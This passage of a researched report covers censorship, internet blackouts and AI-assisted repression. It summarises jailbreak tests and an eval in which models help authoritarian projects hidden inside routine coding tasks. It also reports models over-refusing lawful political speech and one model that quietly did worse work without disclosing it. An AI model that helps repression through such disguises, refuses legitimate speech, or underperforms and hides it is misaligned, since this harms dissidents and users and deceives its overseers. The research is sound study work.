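| Trust in the central government (0–10) | 1.58 points lower |
| Plans to apply to graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points higher, from 21.1% |
| Taking part in protests | No change |

Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news. They doubt that fear kept students away, since payments of $2.50 would hardly overcome it. That argument holds for the students who responded to the payments, but the most frightened may never have activated the tool, particularly as the user agreement stated that the service logged their activity.

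Knowledge spread slowly among students. A student was about 12.7 percentage points more likely to know of a censored event if a roommate had learned of it from foreign news. Chen and Yang used these estimates to simulate giving the tool to every student. In the simulation, free access alone added three percentage points to the share of students who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a leak that exposed the offshore wealth of politicians' families. Access with encouragement raised that share to 98%. Chen and Yang assumed that the government would not react, although a campaign on that scale would probably provoke a crackdown.

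About a quarter of the students dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates in each group. Most of the sample attended one of China's most elite and liberal universities. These students may be more curious than other citizens, but they also already know more, so the effects on the general public could be larger or smaller.

### The day Instagram disappeared

On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers behind the posting experiments, used the block as a natural experiment, meaning an event that resembles an experimental treatment. They sampled 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China. The sample contained an average of 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376, or 53% as many, afterwards.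 The users who posted after the block must all have been evading the firewall.

Many people had only just learned how to get around the firewall. VPN Express, an iPhone app, rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's download rankings overnight. The Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, points out that these people could have installed a VPN earlier but did so only when they lost Instagram. The VPN then gave them access to everything else the firewall blocked. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped more than 600% that day, and many more people read blocked Wikipedia pages, including those on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

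Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People wanted to keep a habit, and keeping it also exposed them to political information. This differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which a ban makes people want the banned thing, because interest in Instagram fell. Almost 80% of the accounts that new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, yet by their second day the newcomers were discussing Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users.

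Hobbs and Roberts estimated that between 8 and 16 million people got around the firewall to stay on Instagram, but the figure depends on guesses about how many users tag their location. A more serious complication is that police had first fired tear gas at the Hong Kong protesters the day before the block, so some people may have installed VPNs to follow the news. Hobbs and Roberts note that Twitter use did not rise sharply in Hong Kong, but people there had never needed a VPN to use it. Their better evidence is that the new users started by following pop stars, which people looking for protest news would be unlikely to do.

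### Fear, friction and flooding

New Books Network's "Margaret E. Roberts, 'Censored'" defines the three types of censorship in Roberts's book. Fear deters people from spreading or reading information by threatening punishment. Friction increases the time or money needed to reach information. Flooding publishes other material to distract or confuse people, or to dilute the information.

The Tanzanian text message threatening treason charges relied on fear, and Togo's daily throttling relied on friction. In an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts said that friction and flooding reroute internet users without making the censorship obvious to them. A page may be slow for ordinary reasons. Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes friction as a tax on information,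 made up of small inconveniences. Most people will not put up with these for news they do not expect to value, so a leaky firewall can work nearly as well as a perfect one. It also lets businesses reach the foreign websites they need.

An example with invented figures shows how this fits both studies. Suppose a user rates the trouble of getting a VPN at 5, the value of Instagram at 8, and the value of everything the firewall already blocks at 2.

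1. Before the block, a VPN would gain her only 2, so she does not bother.
2. If the government blocks Instagram overnight, a VPN gains her 10, so she gets one and can now read the blocked news as well.
3. If the government instead slows Instagram for two years, her friends drift to a Chinese app and Instagram's value to her falls to 1. When the block comes, a VPN gains her only 3, and she stays behind the firewall.

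Chen and Yang cut the cost of a VPN almost to zero, but nearly half the students still didn't use it. Those students must have seen little value in foreign news until the quizzes changed their minds.

### Is quiet censorship really safer?

None of the three studies compares a sudden block with a gradual block of a similar site, so none directly tests the lesson usually drawn from this research, that gradual friction works and sudden, visible censorship provokes evasion. Instagram's block was sudden, but Hobbs and Roberts also consider it important that Instagram was popular, that it had no close Chinese substitute, and that the government did not punish people for using VPNs. China slowed Google for years before blocking it outright in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest this may have been a way to wean users off Google, but they did not measure how many of those users turned to VPNs.

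In Chen and Yang's study, students who noticed that the firewall had blocked The Economist in April 2016 over its coverage of China's leaders spent significantly more time reading it. This is a Streisand effect, but among students who could already get around the firewall with a VPN, so curiosity about the ban probably explains it.

Backfire was also only part of the result, because nearly half of Instagram's mainland users stopped posting there. At the time, the government reportedly feared that pictures of police using tear gas would spread. Over the following months it made VPNs harder to use. A government that needs to keep images from a crowd for one week may accept millions of new VPN users, especially if it can cut many of them off later.

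### Experiments on getting people used to censorship

Visible censorship often provokes little anger, possibly because governments also censor material that has nothing to do with politics. Tony Zirui Yang tested this explanation in two survey experiments, published in 2025. According to the summary *Censoring the Small Stuff*, people who see non-political material censored come to regard censorship as normal, which reduces the backlash against political censorship.

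Citizens may also accept censorship because they take part in it. In Yang's *Participatory Censorship in Authoritarian Regimes*, more than half of respondents said they had reported online content. Supporters of censorship may be more likely to report, so Yang encouraged some respondents to report simulated posts. Those respondents then expressed significantly more support for the censorship system than others did.

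*Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) comes closer to testing flooding. People in China watched short videos about a proposed public security law, and the study measured their willingness to send the government critical feedback. Nationalist videos supporting the law lowered that willingness by 4.8 percentage points, a 42% reduction, while critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. These figures imply that about 11% of the comparison group were willing to criticise the law, against roughly 7% after nationalist videos and 18% after critical ones. A platform that promoted nationalist videos and buried critical ones could therefore greatly reduce the criticism reaching officials without deleting any of citizens' messages to them. Outside an experiment, though, people can scroll past a video, and the effect may fade within days.

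Telling participants how many others disapproved of the law's critics eliminated the effect of the videos. People's beliefs about their neighbours' opinions may therefore matter as much as what they watch.

*Trump's anti-free speech rhetoric increases support for censorship among his voters* (Dolan, 2026) reports a related study from a democracy, which found that when political leaders suddenly endorse censorship, their supporters tend to adopt the same view.

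People surveyed under authoritarian rule may answer cautiously. To check for this, Chen and Yang gave half their participants a list of statements, including one about trust in the central government, and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. They asked the other half directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The share who did not completely trust it was 69.7% by the first method and 68.9% by the second, which suggests that these students answered frankly. The students had been promised anonymity and were unusually liberal, so the result may not hold for surveys of the wider public.

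### Outside China, over years and in a crisis

Most of this evidence comes from China, which has its own large platforms to replace the foreign ones it blocks. Many governments that order shutdowns have no such platforms, so blocking WhatsApp or Facebook may drive more of their citizens to VPNs. Some also punish people for evading blocks, which would discourage VPN use. A VPN is useless in a total blackout because it needs a working connection.

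The studies also provide little evidence about long-term effects. Chen and Yang stopped after 18 months. Hobbs and Roberts followed up in July 2017, when the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among Twitter users who had joined in the week of the Instagram block, about three times as many discussed his death as earlier sign-up rates would have predicted. The effect had lasted nearly three years, though it involved few people.

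Demand for uncensored news may rise sharply in a crisis. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic led more people to evade the firewall, and that they then encountered sensitive political information unrelated to the disease. But big news alone may not be enough. In Chen and Yang's experiment, students who had received encouragement spent 157% more time than usual on the Chinese edition in the week of the Panama Papers, while students with access alone spent no more time on foreign sites when sensitive stories broke.

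The difference may be how directly the news affects people. A student in Beijing could ignore a leak about offshore companies, while residents of Wuhan in January 2020 urgently needed to know how dangerous the virus was. If police shoot protesters in one city, its residents may go to great lengths to find out what happened. People elsewhere in the country may never look, although they include many of the voters, officials and soldiers whose reaction could matter most.

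## Observed and tested uses of AI to silence critics

The automatic filters that King and colleagues tested in 2013 could only match words. Language models can follow what a post means, so they could do some of the work that human censors did. The evidence on whether governments use them this way comes from AI companies' records of their own users, leaked files, purchasing data and researchers' tests of the models.

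### A police campaign in one user's prompts

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described a ChatGPT account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to the report, the user mostly asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad.

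According to one status report, 300 operators in the user's province worked on these campaigns. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. They ran AI models on their own computers to monitor posts, profile targets, translate and write. The user said the teams had tried two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and an image-recognition model.

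Some of the methods were meant to limit what critics could publish. The operators claimed to have filed thousands of abusive reports against the dissident Hui Bo on X and created lookalike accounts so that people searching for him would find the fakes. A Chinese security official described sending a platform forged US county court documents in the hope of a takedown, though the operators did not complete that attempt. Other methods were meant to frighten or exhaust people. False announcements of the dissident Jie Lijian's death spread online in 2023, and the user's reports attribute them to the operators.

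In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report on a campaign with nearly the same themes, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal delayed them by at most two weeks.

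The campaign reached very few people. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. According to another status report, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or under 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

However, view counts are a poor measure of suppression. A forged court order needs to convince only one employee at a platform, and abusive reports can make a dissident lose his audience even if the public never sees them. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Hui Bo's account was still active at the end of November 2025, but X had restricted it.

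### What a company can learn from prompts

OpenAI can see what a user types and uploads and what the model answers. This proves that somebody wrote the plan and the status reports, but not that the events in them happened, because people have reason to exaggerate when they report to their superiors.

The Takaichi campaign has the strongest outside evidence. The status report named an unusual Japanese hashtag, which OpenAI found on several platforms from late October, alongside images about far-right links and American tariffs. The user had proposed both themes before those posts appeared, so they probably did not invent the report after seeing someone else's campaign online.

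The claims about Hui Bo are harder to check. Lookalike accounts exist, but only X can see who reported him and whether the reports caused the restriction. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used the local models. Outsiders cannot check the user's link to law enforcement, because OpenAI holds the account records.

This one account is also an unusual sample, because its user discussed secret police work on ChatGPT, a foreign service not offered in China. More careful colleagues would leave no trace at OpenAI. The case therefore shows that such operations exist, but not how many there are or how much of their work AI does.

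AI companies may mostly see the internal paperwork of influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two more groups of accounts that the company banned in October 2026. One was a Russian group that had set up a research centre in Latin America, and the other was an Iranian group that placed articles under invented names. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it create campaign material with ChatGPT. Both groups were trying to spread a message, so they are weaker evidence about silencing critics than the Chinese case.

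### Contractors

A government can also pay a company to do this work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes one group of banned accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients. Its staff mostly posted claims that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. They also asked the model for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li" who was also a target in the February case. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

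A second group of users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked. They asked the model for a concept for software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos, analyse them and send alerts. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it. Such software would help a government that leaves the internet on so that it can identify its critics, as Gohdes argues Syria's government did.

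*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities.

### Leaked files and second-hand reports

Early in 2025 a researcher known as NetAskari found about 300 gigabytes of data on an unsecured server belonging to the Chinese company Baidu. Apostol (2025), in *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, describes 133,000 examples of text on subjects such as corruption, labour disputes, rural poverty, political satire and Taiwan. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports 38 content categories in the data. The China Media Project (2025) found that the files include a prompt that users can paste into a Chinese language model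 with a news article.

The files are good evidence that someone was using language models to sort text by political sensitivity as recently as December 2024, the date of the latest entries. Nobody has established who that was, and Baidu's role is unclear. The files do not show that anyone deleted a post. A label in the data refers to "public opinion work", which includes monitoring as well as censorship. A government that wants to hear about local corruption, as in Lorentzen's model, might flag a post about a corrupt official and leave it up.

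The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes another leak, 399 pages from the Beijing company GoLaxy compiled by the research group Doublethink Lab. The pages include about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, and profiles of 24,000 civic organisations. The clients named include a psychological warfare unit of the Chinese army. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy offers and to whom, but less reliable on how well its products work, because companies that sell to governments tend to praise their own products.

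According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), the research group InterSecLab analysed a third set of leaked files, on Chinese censorship equipment sold to other countries, and found AI at several layers of the system. Software does the first scan, but human censors still decide ambiguous cases because Chinese internet users keep inventing slang and coded references, according to the same commentary.

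The evidence on Russia and Iran is thinner. Hussain repeats an earlier study's report that Russia's Oculus project automatically detects banned text and monitors people who share it, and that Iranian agencies used software to estimate the public mood. These accounts do not include the number of posts either system affected.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses procurement notices, investigations and official statements to compare six surveillance systems, including Russia's Sfera, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and an American network of licence plate readers. In both democracies and autocracies, police gained access to data that other agencies had collected for administrative purposes, and staff did not comply with rules requiring human oversight. The systems do not remove posts, but people who know that the police are watching may stop posting.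 The comparison covers only systems with enough public documentation in English, so it leaves out any that governments have kept secret.

### Facial recognition and protest

The best statistical evidence that AI has helped a government prevent protest predates the widespread use of ChatGPT. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese government purchases of facial recognition systems with news-based records of unrest from the previous decade. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

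Unrest often dies down by itself, so a fall after police buy new cameras is weak evidence that the cameras caused it. The study therefore used changes in the weather, which affect whether people take to the streets but are unrelated to police budgets. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already invested in facial recognition.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on shutdowns provides, but it has gaps. A police force that buys facial recognition may also hire more officers or recruit more informants, and a study may attribute their effect to the cameras. Data drawn from news reports could also miss protests where the police control reporters most tightly.

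The companies that won these contracts later developed more new software for both government and commercial customers, which suggests that spending on repression can speed up the technology's development. In later work on trade, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest, but they found no such pattern in imports of American AI. The trade data do not show whether the technology reduced protest in the countries that bought it.

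*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that such systems cannot free a ruler from the dilemma Wintrobe described. The software learns from evasive and censored data, and its mistakes do political damage. Suppose police monitor 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organising protests, and the software classifies 99% of each group correctly. It flags 990 organisers and 99,990 other people, so only about 1% of the people flagged are organisers. If the police question everyone on the list, they may turn many harmless people against the government, though a ruler who wants the whole population to be afraid may not mind.

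### Asking chatbots to help with repression

Researchers can also test whether a chatbot would help a government that asked. Between March and May 2026, Hussain entered 110 prompts into ChatGPT's public website without logging in and read every answer. Half made their requests in plain language, and half were "jailbreaks", which disguise a request, for example as fiction or an official exercise, to get past a model's safeguards.

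ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. It refused the other 40% of plain requests and about 27% of jailbreaks. When Hussain repeated the 22 failed plain requests with a short standard prefix, eight succeeded.

| Type of request | Prompts | Answered with substantive guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of surveillance combined | 12 | 91.7% |
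| Physical systems, such as camera networks | 15 | 80.0% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 70.6% |
| Inferring private traits, such as health or beliefs | 16 | 68.8% |
| Writing code for surveillance | 17 | 64.7% |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 53.3% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44.4% |

ChatGPT was most cautious about disinformation and censorship, perhaps because such requests are easier to recognise than requests about surveillance. A camera network could be used for repression, but also for running a railway station. Some refusals were incomplete. In one answer, ChatGPT declined to help suppress dissidents, then described how surveillance systems combine data to identify protest organisers.

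These percentages do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps people who want to spy on others. Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT and kept the jailbreak strategies that had worked in a pilot, which probably raised the success rate. One person scored the answers, although scores from two language models matched hers in 84.5% to 95.5% of cases. Hussain did not test whether a web search would have produced the same guidance. A state with skilled engineers would gain little from these answers, but a small police department might gain more.

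Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, including mass surveillance, strategic disinformation and finding a company's critics in its user data. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every direct request and Gemini resisted most, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Hall's results differ from Hussain's, probably because many of Hussain's prompts look like ordinary engineering questions, while Hall's direct requests made the purpose plain. The two studies also scored answers differently and may have tested different versions of ChatGPT, since ChatGPT's public website does not name the version in use.

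Hall then hid the purpose in computer code by giving the models a routine programming task, such as fixing a bug, in software whose files plainly showed that it served an authoritarian project. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, improved a system that flagged content criticising government officials. Claude Opus 4.6 once refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents, but such refusals were very rare. Other language models scored these results, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgement.

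This is probably the more realistic test. A police contractor maintaining a monitoring system does not need to explain what it is for, and may send a model one small file at a time. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. The improvement may be real, but training on a test makes its scores less informative, so Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret.

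### What chatbots will not tell or write

A chatbot can also suppress information by leaving it out of its answers. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Developers must register their services before launch. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that developers had registered 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025.

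In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many on subjects the government is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Unlike a refusal, a confident false answer gives the user no sign that something is missing and no reason to look elsewhere.

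The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that general technical weakness does not explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was also the only one released before the rules took effect. Both patterns are consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove it.

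Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, came closer to isolating a political motive. They gave ten models requests that were identical except for the place. When asked to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city, the Chinese model Kimi provided a practical plan. When the request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

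| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign country | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Open-weight (downloadable) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models were also stricter about organising than about expressing opinions, much as King and colleagues found with human censors. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests only to express support. But they tolerated criticism less than the human censors had. They refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone, although three of the four models could correctly identify such criticism as harmless to public order, meaning that it mobilised nobody, about 95% of the time. Developers have reason to make their models refuse too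 much, because they risk punishment for a forbidden answer but probably not for an unhelpful one.

The American models refused nearly a quarter of the requests set in China but none set in other foreign countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a similar pattern worldwide. The board asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. When asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy, though the board had sent its requests from Australia, where that law does not apply.

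A Thai exile who needs a protest flyer may therefore get less help than an American would. The board could not determine why. Developers might be deliberately restricting the models, or the refusals might come from a general caution about users' safety, since handing out a flyer against a king is more dangerous in Bangkok than in London. The reasons models give for refusing are poor evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to the actual cause. The board also used only a small number of prompts.

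Training data are another possible cause. Models learn from text on the internet, where state media are plentiful and censored posts are missing. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), researchers further trained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one described China as democratic. Past censorship can influence a chatbot's answers even if no government gives its developer an order. A researcher quoted by Tang of the Associated Press suggests that developers stop treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices.

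Audits of which topics AI models will discuss go out of date quickly. According to Global Voices, DeepSeek's R1 model answered in detail about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea at first release, but a version released a few months later was far more guarded. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on Wikipedia topics over three months and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of them and GPT-5 only 1.2%. Outsiders can notice such changes only if they asked the same questions beforehand.

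### Refusals, bans and threat reports as safeguards

A refusal protects critics only if the person asking cannot get help elsewhere, and the operators who targeted Takaichi evidently could. A ban is also a modest obstacle to people who already use VPNs to reach a service closed to them, since they can open new accounts.

Threat reports, in which a company publishes what it found, may do more good. They give platforms, journalists and targets something to search for, and the findings can add up over several years. In May 2024, OpenAI exposed a website that attacked dissidents. When the user in the February case described a site with the same distinctive name, investigators could connect the two. Li Ying can now cite two published reports as evidence that the harassment he faces is organised. However, operators can also read the reports and learn what gave them away.

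The companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's June report concerned attacks on American data centres and on OpenAI itself, so the company had a commercial interest in exposing them. The findings may still be true, but outsiders cannot tell which cases the company left out, or whether it would report a friendly government as readily as a hostile one.

Models that run on a user's own computers avoid all of these safeguards. Their developers cannot see the prompts, ban the user or write a report. The model may still refuse some requests, but the user can rephrase them as often as necessary or retrain the model to comply. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. Running a model at home also protects a dissident who does not want a company to keep a record of what she asks.

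DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, shows that a model's refusals may do little to restrain a government. It offers more help to a Chinese official than to a Chinese citizen asking what the official did. Pan and Xu found that it refused more than a third of questions about Chinese politics, while in Hall's test a later version complied with most direct requests to help with repression.

Some operators still use American models. OpenAI could not say why the contractors in its June report used them when Chinese models were available, but as long as such operators keep using American models, the company will catch some of them.

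Companies may find it hardest to keep refusing when the customer is their own government. Hall describes a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US government, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified work. Hussain reports that the agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance and keeps the models in the cloud, so the military does not receive a copy it could run or alter itself.

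## What automating suppression would change

Governments have needed many people to suppress evidence, including censors to read posts, engineers to shut down networks and police to take phones. Some refuse, and some talk to reporters. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes an essay in which Anthropic's Amodei argues that "the need to have humans carry out their orders" limits how repressive autocracies can be, and that powerful AI would remove the limit. Suppression has also been slow and expensive, and outsiders could often see it happening. AI weakens some of these restraints far more than others.

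### Fewer censors, fewer leaks

A government that wants to check 10 million posts a day needs 10,000 reviewers if each can check 1,000. If each reviewer has a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a given year, we should expect about 10 leaks a year. If a language model instead reads every post and passes only the hardest 50,000 a day to people, the government needs 50 reviewers, and expected leaks fall to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

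This assumes that all reviewers are equally likely to leak, that they decide independently, and that working alongside AI does not change their minds. It ignores the engineers who maintain the model. The 0.1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Reviewers | Yearly chance that each leaks | Expected leaks a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
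| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50 | 2% | 1 | 64% |

The second row is included because 1,000 posts a day is probably too low. A censor at a major Chinese search engine said in 2024 that front-line staff check more than 10,000 items a day (Batke and Edelson, *Service-Level Censorship*). At that speed, the government needs only 1,000 people even without AI. The last row allows for the possibility that the remaining 50 people know more than a junior reviewer did and are more troubled by what they know.

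A single leak could also reveal more. A junior reviewer can describe the posts she saw, while an engineer can copy the written instructions that tell the model what to remove. Data can also be exposed by accident, as the files on the unsecured Baidu server were. On the other hand, automation leaves reviewers with less to tell reporters. The search-engine censor said that AI blocks a lot of content before it reaches people, and "we content moderators can't see that stuff".

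Chinese companies were slow to replace human censors. The Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) counted more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work between 2015 and 2022, and found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis significantly affected hiring. Those data end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they reveal little about the effect of language models. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) found that AI now does much of the censorship and deletes banned material within seconds. Companies still need people to review ambiguous posts and posts in Uyghur and Tibetan. The remaining human reviewers may therefore include those most likely to see evidence of abuses against minorities.

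AI also adds to the censors' work by making posts easy to produce. The South China Morning Post's *China's internet police losing man versus machine duel* reports that a study led by Shao Lei of the Sichuan Police College found that automated accounts were overpowering state censors because "humans get tired easily". His team proposed that the state build its own army of bots.

### Orders that people can refuse

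Insiders have exposed a good deal of suppression. For example, a health worker told Amnesty International that Tanzanian officers were taking wounded patients away.

AI could take over some of this work, such as deleting posts or hospital records, but people would still have to take phones from witnesses or carry bodies from a mortuary. An article in the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy calls this reliance on people authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem", because those who carry out a regime's coercion can shirk, defect or disobey. The problem is smaller for takedowns, which require no physical coercion.

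Automation can also make disobedience riskier. ASPI describes software for Shanghai prosecutors that recommends sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the software recommends prison has to explain why, complete an approval form and send it to a superior, so leniency that might once have gone unnoticed now leaves a record. In Xinjiang, early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow the platform without question.

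Automation would also make responsibility harder to assign. Sania and colleagues found that dividing a system among several agencies and companies spreads accountability among them. If such a system deleted footage of a killing, a court might find a ministry that wrote a general rule, a vendor that trained a model and a platform that ran it, but nobody who chose to delete that video. Software may not carry out orders perfectly either. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

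### Speed and economic damage

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, microphones picked up Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about the conversation. The message appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

Blocking a message before anyone reads it suppresses it far more effectively than deleting it quickly. Suppose 10 people see a video as soon as it goes up, and the total doubles every 20 minutes. About 5,000 people will have seen it after three hours, the deadline Indian law now gives platforms for removal. If one in 100 saves it, about 50 copies survive. A filter that acts before publication leaves only the copy on the witness's phone.

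A government loses much of this speed if it requires a person to approve each decision. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that alerts then pile up faster than analysts can sort them. If the government lets the software act alone, it has to accept the software's mistakes.

AI could greatly reduce the economic damage from suppression. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 and the damage to him from removing posts is 0.1 on the same scale. He gains if removing them cuts his risk of losing power by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The blackout in the earlier example had to cut it by more than two points. He could therefore gain from suppressing complaints that would never have justified a blackout, such as those about a badly run village clinic. He may not have to develop the tools himself, since ASPI reports that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell moderation software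 to other companies.

Selective suppression can still remove harmless material. Jennifer Pan, one of the researchers behind the Chinese posting experiments, told Truex that DeepSeek had deleted a whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall because it touched on Mao Zedong, though she had only wanted ticket information. Law also writes that it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's spending on domestic security, which a Taiwanese institute estimated at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion.

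### What outsiders could still see

Chinese platforms began hiding their censorship long before language models. By 2012 Weibo was hiding some users' posts from everyone else while still showing them to the users who wrote them, as if they had been published. In 2016 WeChat stopped telling users about blocked messages.

To study hidden filtering, researchers have to submit posts themselves, as King and colleagues did in 2013. Chinese officials do not fully trust the platforms either. Batke and Edelson report that in 2020 the internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would automatically post illicit material on commercial platforms and measure their responses. Outside researchers could build something similar, but they would need many Chinese accounts and might endanger the people who registered them.

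The regulator's system could also stop platforms from disobeying censorship orders in ways that benefit users. The social scientist Blake Miller found from leaked censorship records that Weibo sometimes disobeyed government directives because users liked the content. A platform can get away with this only while officials check a small share of what it publishes.

### Blackouts have not gone away

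If AI makes selective suppression easy, governments should need fewer blackouts. But Access Now's count of shutdowns kept rising through 2025, although the count cannot show whether the rise would have been faster without AI.

India fits the idea of substitution better than most countries. Its shutdowns fell in 2025 while Meta's restrictions there rose sharply. But police notices and court orders drove most of those restrictions, so India may have moved from shutdowns to takedowns with AI playing little part. Shutdowns may also have fallen because local unrest declined.

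A government can replace a blackout with filtering only if it controls the platforms that people use. China's government does, but Myanmar's junta does not run Facebook, and WhatsApp encrypts messages so that a government filter on the network cannot read them. If AI begins to replace blackouts, it should do so first in countries with their own large platforms.

A government with advanced AI tools may still want a blackout in an emergency. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to detect women without headscarves. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that the cameras failed to stop the disobedience, and that the regime survived the uprising of January 2026 through extreme violence. The regime also cut the whole country off from the internet. AI may therefore take over routine suppression, with governments still using blackouts when it fails.

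### When a state needs its citizens less

AI could weaken accountability feedback without suppressing anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the wider process gradual disempowerment. They argue that people influence economies, cultures and states both through explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. A state needs workers to tax and soldiers to recruit, so it has reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content even if they cannot vote it out.

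As AI replaces human labour and judgement, states need people less. Wealth also shapes politics and culture, so losing economic influence could weaken people's control over those too, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible. Suppose a state collects 100 in revenue a year, 80 of which depends on people working. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40. If AI did most of the work and human labour brought in only 10, the same strike would cost it 5.

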